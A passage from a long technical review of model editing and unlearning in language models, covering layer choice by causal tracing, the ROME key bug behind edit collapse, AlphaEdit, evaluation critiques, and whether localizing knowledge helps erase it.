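One possible reason is that the edits work anyway. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* attributes the popularity of locate-then-edit methods to their "simplicity and strong empirical performance". A researcher who gets a 99% success rate has little reason to ask whether the argument for choosing that layer was sound. This explains why nobody was forced to change their practice, but not why *Moir*, *Circuit-Diff* and *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing* all ran traces instead of simply picking a middle layer.

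Researchers may also keep tracing because its average result still holds to some degree. All seven papers that rely on tracing look for one layer or band of layers that suits a model or a type of knowledge, and none uses a fact's own trace to decide where to edit that fact. The 2023 study is strongest evidence against choosing layers fact by fact, and Datta and colleagues found that layers chosen by averaged traces beat random ones in all three models they tested. On this reading, much of the continued use doesn't conflict with the evidence, although testing the edits directly would still be a better guide.

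Convention is another likely reason. *Circuit-Diff* explicitly follows Meng and colleagues in choosing its band, while *KnowledgeDebugger* and Reddy and Kuo use library defaults. Following a convention can be sensible, since a new editor is easier to compare with ROME if both change the same weights. Authors may also expect reviewers to ask for a trace when a paper edits a new model, but nothing in the thirteen papers shows that reviewers do.

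*Moir* comes from the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy and *CaseEdit* from the University of Virginia, and neither group helped develop ROME or MEMIT. Tracing therefore probably doesn't survive mainly because researchers are reluctant to give up a method they spent years on. These groups could be attached to work of their own, such as code they had already written, but the papers contain no evidence about that.

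Several kinds of evidence would help to separate these reasons:

- Published peer reviews would show whether reviewers ask for traces, and comparing preprints with final versions would show whether authors added traces in response.
- A comparison of models with and without a preset would show whether researchers trace only when there is no default to copy.
- Papers by the same group from before and after it first cited the 2023 study would show whether learning of the result changed its practice.
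- Authors could say in a survey whether they knew of the result and why they still traced.

The table best supports a combination of convention and the partial success of averaged traces. Convention explains why researchers borrow layers, and the average result gives them a defensible reason to trace a model with no default layer. Both habits probably persist because most edits succeed, which hides the effects of choosing a poor layer. The investment explanation has the least support.

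## The side effects of edits and the methods built to reduce them

An edit to a well-chosen layer can still fail when the prompt is reworded, or it can change other facts. Much of the research since 2023 has been about these failures, especially the damage that builds up from making many edits to one model.

### Edits that hold for one form of a question

ROME's edits were known from the start to work in one direction only and to depend on the subject's name. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, found that even a prompt containing the name may not bring out the new fact. They edited models with zsRE questions, then turned each question into a sentence for the model to complete. When the edit had worked on the question, the model still got the sentence wrong about 70% of the time. After one ROME edit, GPT-2 XL gave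 the year specified in the edit, 1904, when asked for Martha Neumark's date of birth, but it continued "Martha Neumark was born on" with "April 15, 1869".

Both prompts contain the name, so the key should be similar in each. The problem is more likely in the value, because ROME had searched for one that worked with the question.

### Gradual decline and sudden collapse

In most early tests, researchers made one edit, measured the result and started again from a fresh copy of the model. But keeping a model up to date requires making edits one after another, which is called sequential editing. Gupta and colleagues drew four random sets of 1,000 CounterFact facts, with no subject appearing twice, and applied each set to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J one fact at a time. They checked whether new edits worked and how many earlier edits the model had lost. They also tested the models on four standard language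 tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a film review.

With ROME, nearly every edit worked at first, but the neighborhood score fell steadily, and the model gradually lost more of its earlier edits and some of its ability on the language tasks. Then, after 100 to 1,000 edits, the model broke down: it lost almost all its earlier edits, new edits stopped working, and it failed at the language tasks.

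MEMIT caused a longer decline before the model collapsed, after about 1,400 edits in GPT-J, and it erased roughly a third as many earlier edits along the way. Constrained fine-tuning never caused a sudden collapse, but it erased most earlier edits almost immediately.

The edited layer's weights drifted slowly from their original values, then jumped at the point of collapse. The researchers suggest that the other, unchanged layers eventually can't process the edited layer's output properly.

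That explains the slow decline better than the collapse. When the researchers started with a fresh model and first edited the fact at which ROME had collapsed, that one edit disabled the model. These "disabling edits" moved the weights about 400 times as far as normal ones on average. The paper calls them a fundamental limitation of ROME. Two months later, two of the paper's three authors reported that the cause was a mistake in ROME's code.

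### Two different keys in one formula

ROME's key k* is an average over copies of the prompt with random text in front. The formula in the ROME paper uses k* throughout:

Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

As Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, discovered, the released code used a second key in two places. This key, written kᵒ here, comes from the plain prompt with nothing in front:

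Ŵ = W + (v* − Wkᵒ)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀkᵒ)

The intended formula divides by the overlap of k* with itself, which is always positive. The code instead divides by the overlap between two different vectors, which can be close to zero, making the change to W enormous.

For example, the two-entry memory from the earlier worked example has k* = (1,0) and v* = (0,1), and its stored keys include (0,1) and (1,1). If the plain prompt gives the key kᵒ = (1,1.9), the intended divisor is 2/3, but the code uses 1/30.

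| Input | Output before | k* throughout | Mixed keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0), the averaged key | (1,0) | (0,1) | (−19,−18) |
| (1,1.9), the plain key | (1,1.9) | (0.95,1.95) | (0,1) |
| (0,1), a stored key | (0,1) | (0.5,0.5) | (10,10) |
| (1,1), a stored key | (1,1) | (0.5,1.5) | (−9,−8) |

With mixed keys, the memory returns exactly the requested value for the plain prompt, but its outputs for everything else are badly disrupted. This fits the finding that ROME successfully inserted the facts whose edits disabled the model.

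Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, independently found the same fault. In GPT-2 XL, the divisor averaged 0.04 for edits that broke the model and 9.60 for ordinary ones, while the numerator was only about twice as large for the edits that broke it. After the worst of these edits, perplexity on a set of test texts was about 26,000, compared with 69 for the unedited model. Using the averaged key throughout kept perplexity at 71 or below.

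The researchers also worked out why so few facts trigger the fault. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the subject in nearly all the collapse cases was a single token at the very start of the prompt. The first token can attend only to itself, and its internal vector is very different from those of later tokens. Putting random text in front moves the subject out of first place, so the averaged key isn't affected by this difference and barely overlaps with the key from the prompt alone. The newer models they tested, such as Llama 3, put a marker at the start of every text, so the subject never comes first. When the researchers removed the marker, those models collapsed too.

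### What the correction achieved

The corrected version, r-ROME, uses the averaged key everywhere. *Rebuilding ROME* also tested a version that uses the plain key everywhere. The table shows the percentage of tests passed on the ROME paper's cruder measures after 5,000 successive CounterFact edits to GPT-J.

| Version | Rewrite | Paraphrase | Neighborhood | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 62.4 | 59.1 | 52.1 | 57.5 |
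| Averaged key throughout | 97.9 | 96.2 | 59.5 | 80.2 |
| Plain key throughout | 99.9 | 94.1 | 52.6 | 75.6 |

Using the same key consistently matters more than which key the code uses. In the first row, the model still passed 62% of the rewrite tests after the original code had wrecked it, because passing only requires the new answer to be more probable than the old one. A model that ranked the two at random would pass half the time.

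r-ROME ends the sudden collapse but doesn't end the slow decline. When Gupta and colleagues made the same 5,000 edits separately, each on a fresh model, 80.6% of neighborhood tests passed, about 21 points more than after the sequential edits. They acknowledge that performance on other tasks still degrades at scale.

The correction also leaves most of the facts that used to cause collapse unedited. Yang and colleagues found that, with consistent keys, only 5% of these cases in GPT-2 XL and 31% in GPT-J took the new answer. This happens because the plain key's output hardly changes, as the second row of the worked example shows. When they also put random text in front of the test prompts, success rose to 100% in both models, but only 17% of the edits in GPT-2 XL and 33% in GPT-J carried over to paraphrases. Few users would want to add random text to their questions, but the problem affects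 few facts.

MEMIT didn't collapse on the facts that disabled ROME. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli suggest that spreading the change over several layers protected it. A simpler reason may be that, for a single fact, MEMIT divides by the overlap plus the constant λ, which is 15,000 for GPT-J and keeps the divisor far from zero.

### Keeping updates away from stored facts

Even a correct ROME or MEMIT update changes the layer's output for stored keys a little, and over thousands of edits these small changes add up. AlphaEdit, which appeared at a 2025 machine-learning conference, allows only updates that lie in the null space of the stored keys, meaning the directions that those keys don't use. If K₀ holds the stored keys, the change Δ to the matrix has to satisfy

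ΔK₀ = 0

An editor can multiply any update Δ by a projection matrix P that removes every direction the stored keys use. The restricted update, ΔP, doesn't change the layer's output for those keys, however large Δ is.

Suppose each key has three entries, and the third is zero in every stored key. The output for a new key (0.6, 0, 0.8) needs to change by a vector g. An unrestricted update might be g times the row (0.6, 0, 0.8), which would also change the output for the stored key (1, 0, 0) by 0.6g. The restricted update is g times (0, 0, 1.25), which gives the new key its full change, since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1, and leaves the outputs for stored keys unchanged. But if the new key's third entry were only 0.1, the row would have to be (0, 0, 10), and a later key with a sizable third entry would get a large unwanted change.

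In a real model, the null space is strictly speaking empty. Gupta and colleagues point out that C is invertible as long as the editor preserves enough independent keys (6,400 in GPT-2 XL), which they say always holds in practice. The stored keys then use every direction at least slightly, so AlphaEdit treats a direction as free when they use it very little. Its protection is therefore approximate and depends on the text used to estimate C. That could be why, in the *Moir* experiments, AlphaEdit did far less damage when C came from the model's own text than when it came from Wikipedia.

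AlphaEdit also adds the keys of earlier edits to the protected set. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, did the same for the other editors in their comparison. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100, MEMIT produced the new answer for 98.2% of CounterFact prompts and AlphaEdit for 95.6%. These figures measure only whether edits succeeded, so AlphaEdit may still have done less damage elsewhere. They do suggest that protecting the keys of earlier edits, which any least-squares editor can do, is much of what lets a model keep those edits.

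### Broken rings

None of this explains why changing one fact should hurt a model's reasoning. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* studies this question using a two-layer transformer trained from scratch on an invented world, where the researchers know every fact and how the facts relate. The world has 2,048 entities arranged in a ring, in three different random orders. For each order, eight relations give the neighbors one to four steps away in either direction. The researchers trained the model on random walks through these relations, and it recalled between 94% and 99% of the facts. When they plotted its internal vectors in two dimensions, the entities formed a ring.

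The relations constrain one another. If an edit changes which entity comes after entity 1, it contradicts facts about the entities two, three and four steps away. To measure what an edit does to the ring, the researchers computed the distance between the vectors of every pair of entities before and after it:

R = ‖D after − D before‖ / ‖D before‖

D is the table of all the distances, and ‖D‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the distances between three entities are 3, 4 and 5, and an edit increases the last one to 7, R is 2/√50, or about 0.28. R is zero only if every distance stays the same.

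The next table shows how ROME affected relations it was not meant to change when it replaced a correct answer with another some steps away on the ring.

| Steps from old answer to new | Change in recall (points) | Mean R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.9 | 1.80 |
| 2 | −66.7 | 20.84 |
| 3 | −75.5 | 25.32 |
| 4 | −75.4 | 27.28 |

Edits that corrected a fact the model had learned wrongly also lowered recall by about 22 points. Across those edits, R accounted for about 90% of the variation in lost accuracy.

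The researchers then used MEMIT to change Llama 3 8B's answers about which month comes eight, nine or ten months after a given month. The vectors for the twelve months also form a ring in that model. The further the new answers were from the right ones, the more the ring distorted and the worse the model did on a general reasoning test.

Distortion and lost accuracy are strongly linked, but the paper does not claim to prove that one causes the other. A more distant answer may need a larger change to the weights, which could cause both. A two-layer model is also a harsh setting, since an edit to one MLP alters half of its MLPs. The most useful result is the steep drop between one step and two, which suggests that an edit does little harm when the new fact nearly fits what the model already represents.

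### Tests that supplied part of the answer

The studies above mostly rely on the usual measures of a successful edit. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether those measures match what a user would see. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three well-known question-answering collections, and edited three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on the questions each had answered wrongly. The average success rate on the usual tests was about 96%. When they scored the edited models as ordinary question-answering systems, the average for Llama 2 was 38.5%.

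That average covers six quite different editors. ROME scored 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%, while GRACE, with its separate store of edits, scored 1.2%.

The usual tests help the model in two ways. They feed it the correct earlier tokens as it answers, so one mistake can't lead to another (this is called teacher forcing), and they cut the answer off at the length of the right one. To see how much the cutoff matters, the researchers let Llama 3 8B write freely and had another language model judge the results. The table shows the percentage of edited questions that Llama answered correctly, according to the judge.

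| Editor | Question only, cut to length | Question only, model stops itself | With instructions, cut to length | With instructions, model stops itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 20.2 | 75.1 | 52.8 |
| ROME | 95.4 | 47.8 | 78.3 | 55.6 |
| MEMIT | 88.6 | 46.1 | 70.4 | 52.9 |

In many of the failures, therefore, the model gives the right answer first, then keeps repeating it or adds something false or irrelevant. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model gave Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen's name again and again. A reader could still find the answer there, so the low scores mix plain failures with answers that start correctly but end badly. The usual tests don't reveal either problem.

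After 1,000 sequential QAEdit edits, ROME's success rate was 0.1% in all three models, even with the corrected version of its code. On the usual, more generous measure, it was 3% to 11%. Fine-tuning kept the most edits, 40.5% on average, but the models then scored between 0.4% and 20% on unrelated questions. MEMIT did best when it made all the edits in a single batch, but no editor in the batch tests reached 30% with 1,000 edits.

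This looks very different from the 97.9% that *Rebuilding ROME* reports after 5,000 edits, but the models, facts and tests all differ. *Rebuilding ROME* tests whether the model ranks the new answer above one particular old answer, which is much easier than writing out the new answer.

### Negated prompts

Liu and colleagues tested whether an edited model accounts for the words around the subject. In one example, the edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited model should not complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". The researchers tested nine editing methods on two models. They also ran the reverse test, editing with the negated sentence and testing with the ordinary one.

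The table shows how often Llama 3 8B produced the new answer after AlphaEdit edits. A good editing method would score high in the first column and low in the other two.

| Dataset | Ordinary edit, ordinary prompt | Ordinary edit, negated prompt | Negated edit, ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 95.6 | 73.1 | 83.0 |
| zsRE | 94.2 | 87.5 | 86.8 |
| MQuAKE | 91.4 | 53.4 | 73.2 |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 65.4 | 4.2 | 36.2 |

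Other editing methods performed similarly. In the last row, the model rarely gave the new answer to a negated prompt, so Liu and colleagues overstate the result when they say that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets.

ROME's formula predicts the problem. Text after the subject can't affect the key, so the edited layer adds the same vector whether the subject is followed by "is" or "is not". Later layers have to handle the negation, and the search for that vector doesn't optimize for this. But part of the effect may have existed before the edit. Language models often handle negation badly, and an unedited model that completes the negated sentence with "French" would be making the same kind of mistake. The main tables leave out the unedited models, so they don't show how much of the effect the edit caused.

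The second test's results are harder to explain that way. Edited models had to judge whether a statement such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" was true. In Qwen2.5 7B, AlphaEdit's success rate on CounterFact dropped from 86.0% on the usual prompt to 31.2% on this one, and MEMIT's from 93.4% to 37.3%. Guessing would get about half right, so the edited models seem to have rejected most of the facts they had just been given.

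Liu and colleagues compare editing to adversarial attacks, in which a tiny, meaningless change to an input makes a model give a chosen output. They argue that searching for the smallest edit that produces the new answer encourages similar shortcuts. The test results are consistent with this argument but don't identify any particular shortcut inside the models.

### What should an edit change?

All these tests depend on somebody knowing what an edited model should say. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024), Hase, Hofweber and colleagues question whether anybody does. Hase had led the 2023 comparison of tracing and editing. The 2024 paper treats editing as belief revision, the old philosophical problem of how a rational person should respond to new information. It lists twelve open problems, several of which concern missing information.

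An edit stating that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots doesn't determine whether both are American, both are Canadian or both come from somewhere else. Edits such as "The Space Needle is in London" also come without a source or evidence, which a sensible reader would want before believing them. The benchmarks also have simpler faults. CounterFact gives "actor" as the only right answer for Tom Hanks's profession, whereas a web search lists thirteen professions. Nearly all tests replace a true answer with a false one, so they provide little evidence of how well an editor corrects mistakes, which earlier work by Hase found to be harder.

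The researchers also doubt that a few training steps on one sentence could make a model revise its beliefs rationally, because nothing in its training requires it to revise a belief.

To get a clear standard, they generated a corpus of simple sentences from Wikidata, an open database of facts, and trained a language model on it from scratch. Some facts in the corpus depend on others. For example, people who studied at a school of architecture are more likely to be architects. They then fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences. This model updates its probabilities by the rules of probability theory, so its answers after an edit are correct by construction. In an invented example, 80% of the school's graduates and 2% of other people are architects. An edit that says someone studied there should raise the probability that she is an architect to about 80%. If the probability stays near 2%,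 the model has learned the new fact but not what it implies. The edited language models generalized poorly in this way, and their probabilities consistently differed from the Bayesian ones.

The setting is artificial and the model is small, but this test can't be accused of asking for the wrong answer.

### Which findings changed the methods

Some of these findings changed practice much faster than others.

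| Finding | What came with it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing doesn't predict where a fact is best edited (2023) | No new method | Several 2026 editors still choose layers by tracing |
| Models decline over many edits (2024) | A way to measure the decline | New editors built to limit it, such as AlphaEdit |
| ROME's code mixes two keys (2024) | Corrected code | Other groups adopted it |
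| Usual tests overstate success (2025) | A new benchmark with public code | Datta and colleagues' main measure in 2026 still uses teacher forcing |

The corrected version of ROME spread quickly. Gupta and colleagues used it in their comparison of ROME and MEMIT, Yang and colleagues used it in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, and Datta and colleagues used it in their sweep over layers. The correction changed a few terms in a formula and would have improved results for most people who adopted it.

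The availability of a fix only partly explains which findings researchers acted on. *The Mirage of Model Editing* also came with an alternative way to evaluate editors, but adopting it makes every editor look worse, including the one a researcher is proposing. No fix existed for the decline over many edits when Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli described it, but their finding gave other groups a number to improve and a reason to publish a new editor. The tracing result offered neither, and researchers could usually ignore it without much consequence.

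Researchers seem to change their methods quickly in response to a finding when doing so improves their own results. This is based on four cases, and the evaluation critiques have had less time to influence methods than the other findings.

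## Whether localization helps to erase knowledge

Researchers who replace a fact seldom need to know where the model stores it, because a strong enough new vector at almost any layer outweighs the old answer. Unlearning, which means making a trained model lose specified knowledge, seems harder because a fact that remains in the weights has not been lost, even if the model rarely produces it. So far, targeting the weights that hold the knowledge has helped little on standard unlearning tests. It may help a model resist later attempts to recover the knowledge, but the experiments that suggest this lack an important control.

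### Losing a fact and replacing it

Suppose a model has memorized someone's phone number and that person wants it removed. The ideal result is the model that training without the person's data would have produced. Researchers try to approximate that model by updating the existing one, and they test the updated model on a forget set (what it should lose) and a retain set (what it should keep).

The main test of an edit is whether the new answer becomes likely. Unlearning introduces no new answer, so a test can only check that the old one is gone. But a model can stop giving a phone number, for example, either because its weights no longer hold the number or because a change elsewhere in the model suppresses it. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) call the first case erasure and the second obfuscation.

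Recovery tests are meant to show whether a fact was erased or only hidden. Some prompt the model for the fact in another form, such as a multiple-choice question. Others briefly retrain the model on some of the removed facts and test it on the rest. If the model then answers correctly about those, it probably still had them, because the retraining didn't include them. This reasoning works only if knowing some of the facts doesn't help in guessing the others.

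In the 2023 study, tracing added at most 0.003 to R² when the aim was to erase a fact. The study did not test whether edits erased the fact or only hid it, so an edit that hid the fact could get a full rewrite score.

### Located weights and random weights

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) compared updating weights chosen by localization with updating weights chosen at random. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B to forget a tenth of TOFU, a standard set of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. They selected weights in units of value vectors, the columns of an MLP's second matrix.

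Three existing methods ranked the value vectors by relevance to the forget set. Activations uses how strongly the vectors respond, while MemFlex and WAGLE use gradients. Lee and colleagues updated only the top 10% of vectors, using negative preference optimization (NPO), an unlearning objective that makes the unwanted answers less likely than they were in the original model.

They scored the results in two ways:

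- Extraction strength measures how much of an answer a tester has to supply before the model completes the rest. By blending the unlearned weights with the original ones in different proportions, the researchers got a curve of forgetting against retention, and they report the area under it.
- Forget quality is TOFU's own measure. The researchers read it at the point where the model's general usefulness had dropped to 95% of its original level. Values closer to zero are better, and the models started at about −20 and −21.

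| Vectors updated | Llama, area | Llama, forget quality | OLMo, area | OLMo, forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10% | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

The random choice came first in every column. The comparison is slightly unfair to MemFlex and WAGLE, which were designed for units other than value vectors. When Lee and colleagues repeated WAGLE's original procedure, which ranks individual weights and updates the top 80%, random weights still did better on both area (0.536 against 0.532) and forget quality (−11.40 against −13.54). In two other variations on Llama, WAGLE had a slightly larger area than the random choice but worse forget quality.

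These results could mean that the three methods identify the wrong part of the model, or that targeting the right part doesn't help to erase knowledge. To find out which, Lee and colleagues inserted the knowledge themselves, so that they knew where it was stored.

1. They fine-tuned a model on the part of TOFU that it should keep, updating all its weights.
2. They picked 10% of the value vectors at random and trained only those on the part it should forget.
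3. They unlearned that part twice from the same starting point, once by updating the vectors that had learned it and once by updating a different random 10%.

They ran this with four unlearning objectives on both models, which gives 16 comparisons across the two measures. The vectors that held the knowledge did better in nine comparisons and the other vectors in seven, about what chance would give. No difference was statistically significant, and the smallest p-value was 0.31. With NPO in Llama, for example, the area was 0.619 for the vectors that held the knowledge and 0.625 for the others.

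These objectives may not benefit from the right location because they train the model on its final outputs and don't specify how the weights should change. Lee and colleagues therefore trained each layer's MLP outputs to match those of the model from step 1, which had never seen the forget set. The wrong vectors could reproduce these outputs about as well as the right ones.

When the researchers update the wrong vectors, the ones that learned the forget set don't change, so whatever they hold is still there and the model has learned to cancel it. By construction this is closer to hiding the knowledge than to erasing it, though the paper doesn't point this out. Yet it scores as well as updating the right vectors. Either location doesn't matter for unlearning, or these measures can't detect the difference it makes. Extraction strength is a stricter test than asking the question once, but Lee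 and colleagues don't report trying to bring the knowledge back by retraining.

### The layers that look a fact up

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) found that location matters when erasing knowledge. It compared two ways of choosing which weights to edit. Output tracing, which includes causal tracing, ranks parts of the model by their effect on the final answer. The alternative targets the MLPs that look up a fact. These are the early MLPs that enrich the subject's vector in the staged recall that Geva's group described.

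The main dataset covered 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football. To find the lookup layers, the researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read an athlete's sport from the model's internal vectors. The probes' accuracy rose sharply between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma 7B and between layers 2 and 8 in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, so they chose the MLPs in those layers. For CounterFact, whose answers are too varied for probes, they first found the components that write the answer directly to the output, then chose the MLPs that most affected the answer through those components.

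The researchers fine-tuned only the weights chosen by causal tracing, by lookup or at random, using the same number of parameters each time. They also trained all the MLPs and, separately, the whole model.

In most of the experiments the model had to learn a wrong answer, so they tested editing more than removal. In one, the model was trained to assign each of 16 or 64 athletes one of the other two sports. Every choice of which weights to edit worked about equally well on the training prompt. On multiple-choice questions, editing the lookup layers produced the new answer with an accuracy more than 40% above the alternatives. The models were then briefly retrained on the true sports of half the edited athletes. Models edited at the weights chosen by causal tracing recovered up to 63% of the true answers for the other half, while models edited in the lookup layers recovered about 20%.

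This is the paper's main evidence that the choice of location affects whether knowledge comes back, but it mainly shows that output tracing picks bad locations. The paper's appendix describes full-model training, training of all MLPs and both random choices as "competitive" with the lookup layers on this test. The retraining test was also informative in only one task. In CounterFact, no method let more than 7% of the facts return, and when the edit covered every athlete in a sport, the old answers came back completely whichever weights the researchers had changed.

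Even a low recovery rate is hard to interpret because the edits inserted a new sport. Guessing among three sports would be right a third of the time, so if the 20% is plain accuracy, the edited models were probably still giving the inserted answer. That doesn't show that they had lost the true one.

In one experiment, Guo and colleagues tried to make a model forget the sport of every basketball player without teaching it a different one. The table gives the model's accuracy in percent, with general knowledge measured on MMLU, a standard exam-style test.

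| Weights updated | Basketball players | Other athletes | Basketball players, multiple choice | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching (a fast form of tracing) | 0.0 | 100.0 | 76.7 | 60.2 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 99.8 | 84.9 | 61.1 |
| Lookup layers | 0.2 | 99.5 | 11.0 | 61.3 |
| Random | 95.2 | 98.0 | 82.2 | 61.2 |
| All MLPs | 0.0 | 99.4 | 27.9 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 98.5 | 19.6 | 59.5 |

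Editing the components selected by attribution patching appears to erase the facts completely when the model is tested on the ordinary prompt, but the model still picks basketball for three quarters of the players when given a list of options. This shows that a fact can seem erased when it is only hidden. Updating the lookup layers avoids this problem, but so does updating the whole model, and their results differ by about nine points.

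The multiple-choice questions offered four sports, so a model that had never heard of these players would be right about 25% of the time. Scores of 11% and 19.6% suggest that the models learned to avoid the answer "basketball", which is an easy way to pass because every athlete in the forget set plays basketball and nobody in the retain set does. The failure with randomly chosen weights is also hard to interpret, because Guo and colleagues tuned the training settings for causal tracing, the lookup layers and the whole model, but reused the causal tracing settings for the random weights.

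Probes on the edited models gave further support. After edits guided by tracing, a probe could still read the true sport from the early layers almost perfectly, while it was least accurate after lookup edits. But the researchers had used probes to choose the layers for the lookup edits, so edits there were the most likely to change what probes read. In Gemma 2 9B, training the whole model or random MLPs did about as well as the lookup edits.

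The poor results for tracing may depend on how the researchers traced. In Gemma 7B, both tracing methods scored late MLPs highest, well outside the lookup layers. But the *Moir* team's averaged traces of Llama 3.1 8B had pointed to blocks within layers 2 to 8, the range that Guo and colleagues found with probes in Llama 3 8B. An averaged trace like those ROME and MEMIT rely on might therefore have identified much the same weights as the probes.

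### Personal details in known weights

Boglioni and colleagues combined planted knowledge with a retraining test. They split the invented profiles of 1,200 people, with details such as email addresses and phone numbers, into six groups. The model trained on a mixture of these profiles and ordinary text. Each group's profiles could update only that group's 5% of the weights, which were scattered at random through most of the network. Ordinary text updated all the weights. Three groups became the forget set and the other three the retain set.

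They then compared three existing methods with an "oracle" that updated only the weights known to have learned the forget set. They measured precision as the chance that a method changed a randomly chosen weight in that set more than a randomly chosen weight outside it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table shows the results for email addresses in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The middle columns give the percentage of the answers' tokens that the model still got right.

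| Method | Forget set | Retain set | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2 | 58.8 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8 | 98.0 | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7 | 100.0 | 0.515 |
| Oracle | 1.6 | 100.0 | 0.915 |

SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, updates the whole model. AlphaEdit and MemFlex edit only selected layers or modules, yet their changes were no more concentrated on the right weights than expected by chance. The researchers took AlphaEdit's layers, 4 to 8, from earlier work instead of running a trace. Selecting whole layers or modules is too coarse to match scattered weights closely, but the two methods' precision was no better even within the modules they edited.

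In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, the oracle's advantage was mostly that it did less damage. SimNPO lowered the model's MMLU score by 25 to 31 points, depending on the kind of detail removed, while the oracle never lowered it by more than 1.5.

To test whether the removed details could be recovered, Boglioni and colleagues retrained the models on other people's details and counted how many of the removed profiles leaked. Many email addresses came back after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, fewer after SimNPO and fewest after the oracle. For phone numbers and driver's licenses, SimNPO resisted recovery as well as the oracle did, although it had barely favored the right weights. Targeting the right weights more precisely therefore went with greater resistance for some kinds of detail but made no visible difference for others.

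Boglioni and colleagues conclude that precise targeting can make unlearning more robust. But their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of location, because the oracle also uses a different objective from SimNPO, with its own tuning. They didn't test the oracle's objective on an equally large random set of weights, which is the comparison that Lee and colleagues made.

In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) planted 36 synthetic facts in Qwen2.5 7B through known weights, then compared unlearning in the model's own weights with unlearning in LoRA, a small set of extra weights added to the model. Their localization score identified where a fact had entered almost perfectly, at 0.981 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. But unlearning through LoRA worked better for 35 of the 36 facts, and the place where a fact had entered was the better place to unlearn it for only 17. The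 study did not include a recovery test.

The entry point matched the winning method for 17 of the 36 facts, which is about what one method's 35 wins would produce. The researchers report results for 18 pairs of facts, which suggests that half entered by each route. If so, a method that wins nearly every time will match the entry point for about half the facts, however good the localization. The outcome depended on the type of intervention and hardly at all on the individual fact.

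On a version of TOFU, with Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B, Qian and colleagues also compared ten ways of choosing about six million MLP weights with their own method, which ranks weights by the predicted effect of the actual unlearning update. Judging by how far each fell short of that method, a random choice beat seven of the other nine, including MemFlex and WAGLE, under both objectives tested. This agrees with Lee and colleagues. The best weights also depended on the objective. Sets of equal size selected for NPO and SimNPO shared only about 14% of their weights.

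### Where the disagreement comes from

The seemingly contradictory findings of Lee and colleagues and Guo and colleagues can both hold if the stage of recall matters and the exact weights within a stage do not. In their controlled experiment, Lee and colleagues sampled both the right and the wrong vectors at random from the whole network, so each set covered early, middle and late layers about equally. The experiment shows that it hardly matters which tenth of the vectors one updates when both tenths cover the same layers. Guo and colleagues compared early MLPs with parts of the model that act later. If attention extracts a fact after the early MLPs have supplied it, changing the extraction step may block one form of the question and leave the others working.

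The studies also used different tests. Guo and colleagues found little difference between their choices of weights on the prompts they had trained on. Differences appeared when they tested with multiple-choice questions and retraining, which Lee and colleagues did not use.

*LACUNA* adds another possible reason, which is where the model stores the knowledge it should keep. Its forget and retain profiles were trained into separate weights, so an update confined to the forget set's weights can't change the weights reserved for the retained profiles. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, training on the retain set had updated every weight, so the right and wrong vectors were equally likely to matter for that set. Precise targeting can protect other knowledge only if that knowledge is stored in different weights, and Boglioni and colleagues accept that ordinary models may not separate memories this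 way. They suggest confining sensitive data to chosen weights during training so that its location is known in advance.

Knowledge planted by fine-tuning may also be easier to remove cleanly than knowledge from ordinary pretraining. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that NPO and SimNPO acted selectively when fine-tuning had put both the targeted and related text into the model, but disturbed related text much more when the target was spread through pretraining. Of the studies that compare places to update, only the one by Guo and colleagues used facts learned in pretraining.

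Adding a retraining test to the controlled experiment by Lee and colleagues would address the main gap. Unlearning in the wrong vectors leaves the vectors that learned the forget set intact, so brief retraining might only have to undo the suppression. If the facts came back faster in that case than after unlearning in the right vectors, location would matter for erasure even though ordinary tests miss the difference. If they came back equally fast, updating the right vectors would also be hiding the knowledge, and knowing where it was stored would not protect against recovery.

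## What a successful edit shows about location

Most of the studies covered so far start from a location and test whether it is a good place to edit or erase something. Researchers also reason the other way, concluding that a behavior was located in a place because editing that place changed the behavior. Meng and colleagues did this when they took ROME's success at the traced layers as confirmation of where GPT models store facts.

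### The argument from a successful edit

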